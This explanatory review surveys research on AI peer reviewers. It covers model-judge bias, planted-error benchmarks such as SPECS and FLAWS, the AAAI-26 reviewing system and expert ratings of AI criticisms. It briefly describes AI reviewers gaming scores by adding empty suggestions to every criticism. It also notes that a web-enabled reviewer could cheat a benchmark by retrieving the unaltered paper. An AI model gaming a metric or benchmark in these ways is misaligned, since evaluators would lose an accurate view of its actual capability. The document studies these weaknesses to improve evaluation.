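In *ScholarPeer*, Goyal, Parmar and colleagues (2026) mainly compared reviews in pairs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could search the web, a paper and two anonymous reviews in random order. One review always came from ScholarPeer, the team's own AI reviewer, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude chose the better review on technical accuracy, constructive value (the criterion closest to actionability), analytical depth, assessment of the paper's significance and overall quality. The test set contained 1,786 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2025.

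When judges compare two reviews, they don't have to decide what deserves a 2 and what deserves a 3. They also don't need a formula like ReviewEval's, but without one, nobody can see how they weighed one quality against another. Both reviews could also be poor, since a win shows only that one was better than the other.

The team therefore added a score called H-Max, which runs from 1 to 10. For each aspect, the judge finds the strongest points made by any of the paper's human reviewers and assigns them a 5. ScholarPeer averaged 5.87 for constructive value and 5.85 for analytical depth, so the judge rated it slightly above the best human points.

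Which AI reviewer is rated deeper can depend on whether the judge scores the reviews on H-Max or compares them directly with each other. One rival system, AgentReview, running on Claude with web search, scored 4.85 for depth on H-Max, a full point below ScholarPeer. In direct comparisons, the same judge found AgentReview's review deeper for 58.8% of papers and ScholarPeer's for 29.5%, though ScholarPeer still won narrowly on overall quality.

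The result may also depend on which model is the judge. When AgentReview ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same search tool, ScholarPeer won on depth by 77.1% to 16.4%. Claude may write deeper reviews than Gemini, or the Claude judge may favour Claude's writing. Goyal and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemini as judge and Claude as the model inside every multi-agent system, and ScholarPeer still won nearly 80% of the time against both AgentReview and AI Scientist. This is good evidence that its advantage doesn't depend on one model, but the test can't show whether a judge favours reviews from its own model family, because those competitors all used the same model.

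### Applying usefulness scores to years of human reviews

Researchers can score human reviews the same way, for instance to test the common complaint that reviewing has got worse as conferences have grown. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* samples up to 1,000 reviews from each year of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences. Review forms changed over the years, so GPT-5.2 first rearranged each review into a list of separate points.

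The study scores each review in six ways. It measures the amount of content by the review's length and number of points. It measures actionability by the RevUtil judge's score and a count of sentences containing a request to the authors. It measures grounding by the RevUtil judge's score and a count of explicit references such as "Section 3" or "Figure 1". The team rescales all six measures from 0 to 1 and averages them.

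The median score showed no consistent decline at any of the three venues. The clearest changes were increases at ICLR in 2021 and 2025 and at NeurIPS in 2025, and even these may be too small to matter. The worst tenth of reviews showed no steady decline either.

The highest- and lowest-scoring reviews suggest that the score does measure something. The highest, from ICLR 2021, ran to ten pages, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship. The lowest, from ICLR 2019, read "I will add it tomorrow", but the reviewer never did. On 100 reviews, the average score correlated at about 0.6 with quality ratings from an earlier dataset. When three researchers rated the same reviews under new guidelines, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.8.

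The finding is narrower than the study's title suggests. Four of the six measures are counts that tend to increase with length, and none measures whether a criticism is correct, so reviews could have become less accurate without any change in the score. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review also publish only some of their reviews, and those are probably the better ones.

AI use also makes the 2025 rise at ICLR harder to interpret, because the rise coincided with the conference's trial of AI feedback for reviewers and a sharp increase in AI-generated reviews. Language models write long, itemised reviews full of requests, so they could raise the score even if human reviewers were making less effort. The study measures changes in the score but doesn't investigate their causes.

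The paper suggests that conference growth could explain the complaints without contradicting its result. If one review in 20 is poor, a conference with 10,000 reviews produces 500 poor ones, and a conference with 75,000 produces 3,750. Many more researchers would then have a bad experience to report, even though the average review was no worse.

### Do model judges agree with people?

All these frameworks use language models as judges at some stage, so their results depend on how good the judges are. On 100 papers, Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between their Claude judge and human experts. They call this strong, but the judge's scores account for only about 28% of the variation in the experts' scores. They also report an agreement rate of 88%. When experts compared ScholarPeer with five rivals, on 20 papers each, they preferred it too. A model judge may therefore be good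 enough to identify which of two systems is better on average, but still be unreliable about a particular review.

Agreement among model judges is much easier to get. *EGTR-Review* (2026), which presents another AI reviewer, reports an intraclass correlation of 0.91 among three model judges, where 1 would be perfect consistency. This isn't evidence that the judges agree with people, because models with similar training can share mistaken preferences. The team treated the scores as a supplement and added a human evaluation.

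*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a judge that seems too generous. The researchers generated reviews of 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers. They chose the papers by words in the title, so most likely all were on AI-related topics. GPT-5 then read each paper with one review at a time and scored the review. On average, it gave its own reviews 6.7 out of 7 and the human reviews 3.5 for ICLR, and 6.3 and 4.6 for *Nature Communications*.

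The judge also gave five-point ratings for understanding, coverage, use of evidence, constructiveness and conciseness. Every GPT-5 review at both venues received full marks on the first four. Those four ratings therefore can't distinguish GPT-5's better reviews from its worse ones, and a future model couldn't score higher on them.

The judge favors AI reviews even when another model wrote them. For ICLR papers, it gave reviews by Alibaba's Qwen3 a score of 5.8, far above the human average. But it also detects some real faults. Reviews by Meta's Llama 4 Scout scored 3.5, level with human reviews, and did poorly on evidence because they seldom pointed to particular parts of a paper.

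The judge probably rated GPT-5's reviews highly partly because they were longer and made more points. Its ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words, compared with 454 for human reviews, and contained a median of 36 separate points, compared with 11. In a separate test, GPT-5's reviews covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while one human review covered 27% of those raised by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of points, the difference almost disappeared. Strangely, the judge still gave GPT-5's reviews 4 out of 5 for conciseness, not far below the 4.4 it gave reviews an eighth as long.

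Generic reviews can also score well. Fichtl and colleagues measured generality with GranuScore, on which higher values mean more general statements. Qwen3's ICLR reviews averaged 70.0, which made them slightly more general than the human reviews, at 68.4, that they easily outscored. GPT-5's reviews were noticeably more specific, at 60.7, and covered 46% of the human concerns classed as essential, compared with 26% for Qwen3's. Some of GPT-5's advantage is therefore likely to be real, but the team could not afford a separate expert evaluation, so nobody knows how much.

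Model judges don't always favour AI text. The RevUtil judge, for example, mostly rated human comments above GPT-4's. It scores one comment at a time, so a review can't score higher just for being long. This may explain why GPT-4's comments were rated lower, though they may also have been worse.

A legal example suggests that the problem isn't specific to peer review. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked language models' written answers to an exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still gave every answer a higher score than the human committee did. The two roughly agreed on style and language but disagreed on substance, where GPT-4o gave very high marks for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument. GPT-4o is an old model, and a stronger one might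 mark more strictly. But the same division between style and substance would be hard to detect in a peer-review benchmark without an answer key.

### When a system trains on the score that grades it

A metric becomes less informative once people optimise for it. AI reviewers trained to imitate human reviews, for example, do well when the test is similarity to human reviews. CycleReviewer-8B, one such model, scored 18.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Human reviews scored 17.54 and GPT-5.2 only 12.48. But CycleReviewer-8B reproduced the phrasing of peer review better than its substance. On the five-point scales used by Deng and colleagues, it scored 0.16 points below humans for correctness and 0.70 below for grounding, while GPT-5.2 scored above humans on both.

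Something similar can happen without any training. Kirtani and colleagues built a reviewer around conference guidelines, and a second model revised its prompts over three rounds to fit them better. With GPT-4o, this reviewer had the highest adherence score in their test, 0.68 against 0.57 for the experts. The revisions were also supposed to deepen its analysis, but it scored 0.50 on depth, against the experts' 0.63.

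Training directly on ReviewEval's actionability score would probably go wrong faster, because a model could reach 100% by adding a feasible but empty suggestion to every criticism. Fichtl and colleagues found that AI reviews already include a recommended action for 97% to 100% of the weaknesses they raise, depending on the model, compared with 69% for human reviews. Counting recommendations is therefore a poor way to tell which AI reviewer gives better advice.

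Optimising for a score can still improve reviews if the score tracks something useful and a different grader does the final grading. ActReview was trained on a model's checklist scores, and its advantage in actionability held up when human annotators graded the reviews.

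## How are AI reviewers built, and how many known errors do they find?

To test an AI reviewer without relying on a judge's taste, researchers can insert a flaw into a published paper, such as a false conclusion or a missing comparison, and check whether the review mentions it. In tests from 2025 and 2026, recall (the share of planted errors found) ranged from almost zero to about three quarters, depending on how the system works, which model it uses and how the researchers made the errors.

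### One prompt or several stages

The simplest AI reviewer uses a single prompt, so the model has to follow the argument, check the equations, recall earlier work and write the review in one go. A staged system divides this work into separate requests and passes the results from one to the next.

Early evidence suggested that narrower requests work better. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah planted errors in 13 short papers. GPT-4 struggled to find them when asked for a review, but did better when told to look for errors.

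The system behind AAAI's official AI reviews in 2026 is the largest test of the staged approach so far. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's most capable model at the time.

First, a text-recognition program converted each PDF to plain text with marked-up equations and tables. GPT-5 received this version along with the PDF, because in early trials it had misread mathematics and tables when it had only the PDF. It then worked through five stages:

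| Stage | What the model examined | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main contribution | None |
| Presentation | Clarity, organisation and readability | None |
| Evaluations | Baselines, datasets, measures, statistics and reproducibility | Code interpreter |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Code interpreter |
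| Significance | Closely related work, novelty and missing comparisons | Web search |

At each stage, the model had access to the instructions and findings from the earlier ones. It could run short Python programs in the code interpreter, for instance to recalculate a result rather than estimate it. The team told it to use only published work from relevant venues in its web search and to disregard preprints. That keeps out weak sources, but machine learning papers often circulate for months before publication, so the model could also miss the closest competing work.

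The model then combined its findings into a draft. It reread the draft against the paper, flagged unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations, and revised the draft to address them. The final review listed strengths, weaknesses and references but gave no score or recommendation.

A smaller OpenAI model screened the finished reviews for offensive or biased language, missing sections and anything that might reveal the authors' identities, and people inspected the reviews it flagged. The model wasn't given the paper, so it couldn't catch false criticisms. The team also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews and found one mistake, a real paper listed with the wrong venue. Invented references, a well-known fault of older models, were evidently rare.

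The organisers ran the first 30% of papers through the five stages and inspected the results before continuing with the rest. The system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day for under $1 each, or less than $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated the computing credits. The organisers have withheld the exact prompts to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them, so outsiders can't reproduce the system exactly.

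### ScholarPeer: comparing a paper with earlier work

The search for related work is one of five stages in the AAAI-26 system. Goyal and colleagues gave it a much larger role in ScholarPeer, which consists of several agents, each a model with its own instructions. One agent condenses the paper into its claims, method and evidence. Another searches for related work, identifies gaps in the results and searches again. It ignores anything published after the paper's submission date, so the review can't blame authors for overlooking later work.

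A "historian" agent turns the search results into a short account of how the field has developed. A "baseline scout" looks for competing methods and datasets that the authors left out. Other agents then write sceptical questions about the paper's novelty and technical soundness and try to answer them, using the web for novelty and the paper for soundness. A final agent writes the review from the answers. The process takes about 20 model calls, ten minutes and $1.20.

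To find out which parts of ScholarPeer mattered, the team removed them one at a time and compared the resulting reviews with those of a newer version of AI Scientist on 200 papers. The full system won 85% of these comparisons. It won 79% without the literature search, 76% without the baseline scout and only 59% without the questions and answers. In the main test, with both systems running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving AI Scientist the same search tool lowered ScholarPeer's win rate against it only from 81.3% to 78.6%. Asking specific questions about the paper seems to have helped more than access to the web, though these figures measure which reviews a model judge preferred, not how many errors the systems found.

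ScholarPeer's emphasis on outside sources may make it less likely to catch some errors within a paper. According to a summary of the judge's explanations, AI Scientist was occasionally better at noticing internal inconsistencies, such as mathematically impossible probability ratios.

### ProReviewer: following up suspicious passages

The AAAI-26 system and ScholarPeer follow the same fixed sequence of steps for every paper. *ProReviewer* describes a system that chooses what to read next based on what it has already found. It starts with the paper's title and table of contents. At each step, it can read a section, look up a particular table or equation, or finish the review. It records its findings in a log.

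The log contains open questions, notes and claims from the paper. Each claim is marked as to be verified, supported, weak or invalid. For example, if the introduction states that a method is robust across domains, the system can log the claim, find that the experiments cover only one domain and record the gap. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the final review that doesn't cite entries in the log.

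Citing entries from the system's log makes the review easier to audit. Two experts examined 120 points from 30 reviews and found that the cited entries supported 98% of them. But 13% of the entries misrepresented the paper under review. In one case, the model had taken a number from the wrong row of a table. Overall, 84% of the points were supported by entries that represented the paper accurately.

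ProReviewer takes about 20 steps per paper, but it runs on a small model, so a review costs less than one cent. It can't process figures. The version the team tested has no access to outside literature, so it can't assess novelty or identify important earlier papers that the authors missed.

### The SPECS benchmark

Biswas and colleagues built a benchmark called SPECS to measure which errors the AAAI-26 review system could find. They started with 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference whose source files were public. They used GPT-5.4 to insert five kinds of error into the files, for instance by removing a baseline or misinterpreting data. This produced 783 altered papers, each with one planted error.

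The full system reviewed every altered paper, and so did a model with a single prompt. A model judge counted an error as found only if the review identified it explicitly. Two people who checked 40 of the judge's decisions agreed that 39 were correct. The table shows recall for the single prompt, for the stage responsible for each kind of error, and for the final review:

| Kind of error | Number planted | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
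|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Presentation | 173 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Evaluations | 159 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Correctness | 144 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Significance | 154 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| All | 783 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The full system found 500 errors and the single prompt found 336. Its final review did better than the single prompt on all five kinds of error, and each difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain was largest for story errors, where recall nearly doubled. The gain was about half as large for correctness errors, which the single prompt already found fairly often.

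These results show that the full system works better than one simple prompt, but they don't show why. Besides separate stages, the system had tools, a chance to revise and much more computation. A fairer test of staging would compare the system with several single-prompt reviews, combined into one, that use the same total computation.

Two people examined 35 of the planted errors and agreed that 22 were errors a reviewer should raise. They accepted six of the seven correctness errors, but only three of the seven presentation errors and three of the seven significance errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that the correctness figures are more meaningful than those for presentation and significance.

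### Errors that a system finds but leaves out

The final review did worse than the dedicated stage only in the significance category, where recall fell from 0.53 to 0.45, a net loss of 13 errors out of 154. The model had written down some of these errors, but the review that authors would have received no longer stated them explicitly.

Biswas and colleagues report this loss but don't establish its cause. The most likely explanation is that the model has to drop or merge some findings when it condenses five stages into one review, and a specific objection can become a general remark that the judge doesn't count. The self-critique may also contribute, because it checks the draft against the paper, while objections about significance often depend on other people's work. Some of the omissions may have been sensible, since the human checkers thought few of the significance errors were worth raising.

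ProReviewer's developers tested it on 115 papers from a dataset in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025). Each paper had one planted error in a finding, a result or a conclusion. ProReviewer mentioned 27% of the errors when listing the papers' weaknesses. The best competitor, AI Scientist running on a model about 50 times larger, mentioned 21%, a difference of roughly seven papers that could be chance. CycleReviewer and DeepReview, two systems trained to imitate human reviews, found 2% and 5% respectively.

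The developers then examined 150 errors that ProReviewer missed, 50 of each kind. In 44% of the missed conclusion errors, ProReviewer had already logged the inconsistency, but its review listed other weaknesses instead. In one case, it had logged that a conclusion overstated the results, but its review listed only missing baselines and limited experiments. *ProReviewer* suggests that choosing better which logged problems to report could recover some of these errors without further reading.

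In about half of the result errors it missed, the system hadn't compared an altered number with the relevant table or figure. It also struggled when an edit reversed cause and effect, because "A causes B" and "B causes A" can sound equally plausible unless the reader thinks about how the experiment worked.

The AAAI-26 system shows a similar weakness outside the benchmark. The most common complaint in written feedback on its reviews was poor judgement of novelty and significance. If the main problem is recognising which findings matter most, a stronger search for errors won't solve it.

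### FLAWS: removing the easy errors

Xi and colleagues report much lower recall, largely because they excluded errors that were easy to find. They used 623 papers from ICML 2025. For each paper, a model listed the central claims and altered one or more passages to undermine a claim while keeping the text coherent. A fresh copy of the same model then searched the altered paper, and the team discarded any error it found.

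Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025 errors, of which 1,560 passed all the filters. GPT-5 produced 9,154, of which 632 passed. The team then dropped errors whose files wouldn't compile and kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713 altered papers. On a sample of 59 papers, people judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid scientific errors.

Five models then received the altered PDFs and a direct instruction to find errors. Each could return up to ten passages, ranked by importance. The table shows how often the planted error was among the first one, three or ten:

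| Model | First passage | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's lead in the last column partly reflects how many passages it returned. GPT-5 and DeepSeek typically listed nine, while Gemini listed four. With three passages each, GPT-5 was only 3.5 percentage points ahead of Gemini.

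GPT-5's 39.1% was the best score on errors that at least one strong model had already missed, so it isn't an estimate of how many errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers and can't be compared directly with the 64% on SPECS. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The first column may matter more in practice, because a busy reviewer who checked only GPT-5's top suggestion would have found the planted error in fewer than one paper in ten. To reach 39%, the reviewer would usually have to check about nine passages per paper, most of them presumably unrelated to the error. Like ProReviewer, GPT-5 was better at finding a problem than at ranking it first.

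### Beyond Imitation: serious and minor contradictions

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviewers are more likely to notice a serious error than a minor one. They took 257 papers from five AI conferences and had a model map how the claims, evidence, methods and details in each paper support one another. A main claim has distance 0, something that directly supports it has distance 1, and so on. A second model then rewrote passages at different distances to contradict the original text, producing 1,164 altered papers.

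The team also built its own AI reviewer, called Multi-Layered Review, on Claude Sonnet 4. The system reads the main text three times, first for an overview, then for detail and possible weaknesses, and finally to write the review. This table shows the share of contradictions it found with one review, and with four reviews when any of them could count:

| Distance from a main claim | One review | Four reviews |
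|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8% | 73.4% |
| 1 | 32.4% | 47.2% |
| 2 | 19.6% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| All distances | 28.3% | 41.0% |

The decline with distance is encouraging because it means the system was most likely to catch contradictions of a paper's main claims. These figures are probably slightly too low, since the model judge missed about 13% of the contradictions that people judged the system had caught.

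Three earlier systems, all running on OpenAI models, each found only about 6% of the known errors. To check how much of the gap came from the choice of model, the team tested one of them, LLM-Review, which normally runs on GPT-4.1 and cuts papers off after 6,500 tokens (word fragments). When the team gave it Claude Sonnet 4 and the whole text, the share of errors it found rose from 6.4% to 16.4%. Some of that gain may have come from reading the whole paper rather than from the new model.

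Teo and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to their system's design. But when they combined the three readings into a single prompt, recall was still 24.8% on a subset of the papers, and the cost fell by about two thirds. The instruction to understand the paper before criticising it apparently mattered more than the three separate readings.

Some of the AAAI-26 system's advantage over a single prompt in the SPECS result might therefore disappear if the prompt were better. Running four reviews instead of one helped more than the three readings did, raising recall by almost 13 percentage points. The same model finds different errors on different attempts, so testing each system only once will underestimate what it can find.

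### How many planted errors do people find?

SPECS, FLAWS and *Beyond Imitation* didn't give their altered papers to human reviewers, so they can't show whether AI reviewers find more errors than people do. Human reviewers also miss many errors, so a recall of 64% may not be as poor as it looks next to a perfect score.

*Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes an older experiment in which investigators planted nine significant errors in reports of randomised clinical trials, which assign treatments by chance. Peer reviewers found three of the errors on average, and nearly a quarter of the reviewers found at most one.

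An average recall of one third is low for errors that the investigators considered significant. It can't fairly be compared with the AI figures, though, because the papers, the errors and the field were all different. Journals also normally use more than one reviewer, and two people who each find three errors may find different ones. The experiment does show that an AI reviewer can miss many errors and still add something to human review, provided that it catches some that people overlook.

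### The limits of planted errors

Planted errors don't always resemble real ones. One paper in the *Beyond Imitation* test proposes a way for an image-recognition model to defend itself against manipulated pictures. The original states that the model can do this using its own components, while the altered version states that it needs retraining or outside help. Authors rarely deny their own main result by accident, and a reviewer could notice the problem just from the sudden reversal. In a sample of 50 contradictions, human raters thought 34% didn't flow naturally from the surrounding text, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated.

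Other edits may have been nearly impossible to detect. In the same paper, one contradiction changed a threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 and a number of steps from two to five. No reader could know the new values were wrong unless another passage gave the original ones. Low recall for minor details is therefore partly due to the design of the test.

Teo and colleagues also tested their system on 211 real papers that had been withdrawn by their authors because of an error. The system found the exact problem given in the withdrawal notice for 16% of papers and a similar problem for 26%. This is some evidence that real errors are harder to find. But the papers were mostly from mathematics and physics, and many were long. The system did much worse on papers of more than 20 pages. Some notices were also too vague to match. For example, one gave the reason as "a flaw in Lemma 9", and the judge did not count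 a review that had questioned whether that lemma was correct.

Using models to plant the errors is also a problem because a model might more easily spot the kinds of mistake that it, or a closely related model, would plant. SPECS is open to this objection because OpenAI models both planted the errors and reviewed the papers. The results of Xi and colleagues can't settle whether models have this advantage. GPT-5 found 44% of Gemini's errors and only 31% of its own, but the team had already removed the errors that GPT-5 could find in its own work. The other four models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, which may simply have been harder.

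A reviewer with web access could even find the original paper online and compare the two versions. Teo and colleagues turned off their own system's literature search for this test, but they acknowledge that a system designed to cheat could still exploit the weakness.

Recall also doesn't count false alarms. If two systems each catch the planted error in 64 of 100 papers, but one makes five criticisms per paper and the other makes 30, the second gives authors 2,500 more comments to check for the same recall. In the ActReview study, GPT-5.1 readily criticised things that weren't wrong, so many of those comments could be unfounded. FLAWS limits the problem by allowing only ten passages, but it doesn't measure how many of the other nine deserved criticism. That would require experts to check every criticism.

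Recall also doesn't measure how well a reviewer judges what to leave out. A reviewer who reported only the serious edits in SPECS would score lower than one who listed everything.

Planting errors is least suited to testing whether a reviewer can tell if a paper's question is worth answering. A planted contradiction can be checked against the original text, but a technically sound paper on a trivial question has no correct version to compare it with, and a reviewer needs to know the field to see the problem. *Beyond Imitation* offers some evidence that AI reviews address this kind of problem less than human reviews do. It sorted the weaknesses raised in both by subject and found that human reviewers criticised a lack of novelty more often, while the paper's own system focused on whether the work was valid.

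## Are AI criticisms correct and important in the judgement of specialists?

A planted error tests whether a reviewer notices one known flaw, but people who know the field have to check a review point by point to tell whether its other criticisms are right or worth making. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 review items from the human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The papers come from the natural and health sciences rather than machine learning. Seungone Kim, who led the study, is not the Kim of the ICML 2026 experiment.

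### Three questions about each criticism

*Nature Communications* published 73 of the papers, and *Nature* and its other sister journals published the rest. Thirty-eight are in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health. For each paper, the journal had released the reviews and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so the AI reviewers could read the same version as the human reviewers. About half of the 45 scientists were faculty members, and each rated papers in their own subfield.

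The AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model could open the paper's figures, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web except for the publisher's sites, which the team blocked. The team told each model to make at most five criticisms, all significant, and to back each one with quotations from the paper, its code or other sources. The AI reviews contained 4.2 items on average and the human reviews 8.8.

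The scientists answered up to three questions about each item, in a fixed order that the team calls a cascade:

1. Is the main point correct and clearly stated? If they had any doubt, they were to answer no, and the rating ended there.
2. Is it significant? An item could be significant (acting on it would improve the paper), marginally significant (a typo, for example) or not significant (the review would be better without it). An item in the last group went no further.
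3. Does the reviewer give enough evidence or reasoning to support it?

Because of this order, the scientists don't have to decide how important a false criticism is. An item counts as "fully positive" if it is correct, significant at the highest level and well supported, and the study's composite score is the share of such items.

### Less often correct, more often important

For each paper, the scientists also picked the best and worst human reviews. The table gives averages across papers. The significance score runs from 0 to 2 and covers only correct items.

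| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human on the composite is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 20 percentage points. The smaller leads of the other two models could be due to chance. All three clearly beat the lowest-rated human on the composite, though not on correctness alone.

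The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human reviewer. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms were judged incorrect, compared with one in 13 of the human's. However, a larger share of GPT-5.2's ratings were both "correct" and "significant". Of 442 ratings of its criticisms, 384 were "correct", 260 were also "significant", and 259 of those also passed the question about evidence. Of 1,139 ratings of the human's criticisms, the corresponding figures were 1,066, 570 and 544.

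The result therefore depends mostly on what the scientists considered significant, and they agreed least about that. Two scientists independently rated the same 908 items from 27 of the papers. They agreed on correctness for 86% of items. Where both thought an item correct, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Limiting the AI reviewers to five items probably raised their percentages, though Kim and colleagues describe the limit as a stricter bar for AI. A reviewer who reports only the five most serious problems will have a higher share of significant items than one who lists everything, including typos. The top-rated human's review contained about five fully positive items per assessment by a scientist, compared with about 2.4 for GPT-5.2's, so authors who don't mind skipping the minor points would get more from the human review. A fairer comparison would also ask the human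 reviewers for their five most serious criticisms.

Other parts of the design affect the results in different directions. The human baseline is demanding, because the same scientist who rated the items chose the best human review after reading them all. The rating sheets labelled the AI reviews as AI-generated, so scientists' distrust or admiration of AI may have affected their scores. The template also required AI reviewers to quote their evidence, which human reviewers rarely do, so the AI reviewers' evidence scores partly reflect that requirement.

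The choice of papers limits the findings too. Journals eventually published all 82, so the study can't show how AI reviewers would treat a paper that deserves rejection. The models' training data may also have included the published versions or the public reviews, and blocking websites would not prevent that.

### What the scientists meant by "incorrect"

Two scientists rated each of 908 items. At least one of them marked 165 items as incorrect, but both did so for only 36, so most of these apparent errors are disputed.

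One reason is that the question was about more than factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a 2022 manuscript on simulating electrons with neural networks because a 2024 analysis found the method no better than an older one. The scientist thought the criticism's claims were "actually fine" but marked it incorrect because the authors could not have known about work from two years later.

In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) reused the scientists' ratings and separated errors of judgement from factual errors about the reviewed paper, such as misreading it or saying that it lacks something it contains. Only 2.5% of the comments, human and AI together, contained a factual error. GPT-5.5 sorted the errors using the scientists' written reasons, and two of the researchers largely agreed with it when they checked 178 cases. So the AI reviewers' correctness rates of 82% to 86% don't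 mean that one criticism in six misstates the paper.

The remaining factual errors are hard to catch automatically. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a paper and a comment and asked how likely the comment was to be correct. It would rate a faulty comment lower than a sound one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some "correct" ratings may be too generous. One scientist accepted several criticisms of a genetics method, noting that the points seemed reasonable but that they were not an expert in the analysis. Raters with this kind of doubt are likely to accept a criticism that is confident and technical.

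Results from machine learning look different, partly because the measures differ. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 assess about 23,000 human and AI criticisms of ICLR submissions. It rated 45% unsound, 28% sound but too minor to threaten a main claim, and 27% sound and substantive. On a sample, GPT-5.4 agreed with three experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

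### Where AI reviewers go wrong

The scientists could also comment in their own words, and 260 of their comments described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds.

The most common problem, found in 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know a field's conventions. GPT-5.2 faulted a particle physics paper for not publishing the fitted values and simulation details that outsiders would need to reproduce the result. The scientist agreed that the paper didn't include them, but explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps this material internally and doesn't expect authors to share it. Claude Opus 4.5 called an ecology paper's models weakly predictive because the factors of interest explained only 5% to 36% of the variation in the data. The scientist wrote, "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" and considered 36% impressive.

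A convention can be bad, and an outsider who questions it may help the field. But authors revising a paper can't change how CERN handles its data, and an editor who took the criticism at face value might count it against the paper.

In another 46 comments, the AI reviewer made excessive demands, treating a minor or unavoidable limitation as a serious flaw. One paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to study psychiatric and neurological disorders. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that the disorders may alter gene activity. The scientist assessing this comment considered it accurate but unconstructive, because the authors could not fix the problem. According to Kim and colleagues, no equivalent atlas of patients' brains exists, so a human reviewer would typically ask for a sentence about the limitation in the discussion.

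In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had failed to correct for a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction, with an equation, in lines 489 to 496. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote that a paper on a powerful MRI scanner had left out its imaging methods, but they were at the start of the methods section, without a subheading.

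Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the amount of material. A reviewing agent reads the paper, supplementary files, code and web pages in one session, and when the session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary that can lose details. This explanation is plausible, since one paper came with 129 supplementary files, but the team didn't test it. The cause seems simpler in the MRI example, where the scientist thought the missing subheading had confused the model.

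These three faults need different remedies. Authors can refute a false claim that something is missing by citing the line where it appears. An unreasonable demand based on accurate facts is harder to dismiss, and only someone who knows the field is likely to recognise that it is unreasonable.

### What AI reviewers add and what they repeat

About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26%) matched nothing a human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of the AI criticisms that did have a human match. They gave fully positive ratings to 48% of the unmatched criticisms and 55% of the matched ones. The unmatched criticisms are therefore mostly sound, but somewhat less important on average.

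Many of the AI criticisms come from laborious checks that people skip. In a paper on predicting how proteins interact, GPT-5.2 read the code and found that the authors had used their test data to decide which version of their model to keep. This can make the reported accuracy too high, because the test is no longer independent. The scientist who assessed this criticism confirmed it and noted that the program misleadingly labelled the test score as a validation score. Scientists praised this kind of code inspection in 28 comments. One of them, writing about another paper, admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes so long.

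To measure overlap, the team compared every item in one review with every item in the other reviews of the same paper, 65,704 pairs in all. GPT-5.4 counted two items as similar if they made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, whatever their wording. It was right on 93% of 164 pairs that people had labelled. After the team corrected for its error rates, 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3% of pairs from two humans and 5% from a human and an AI.

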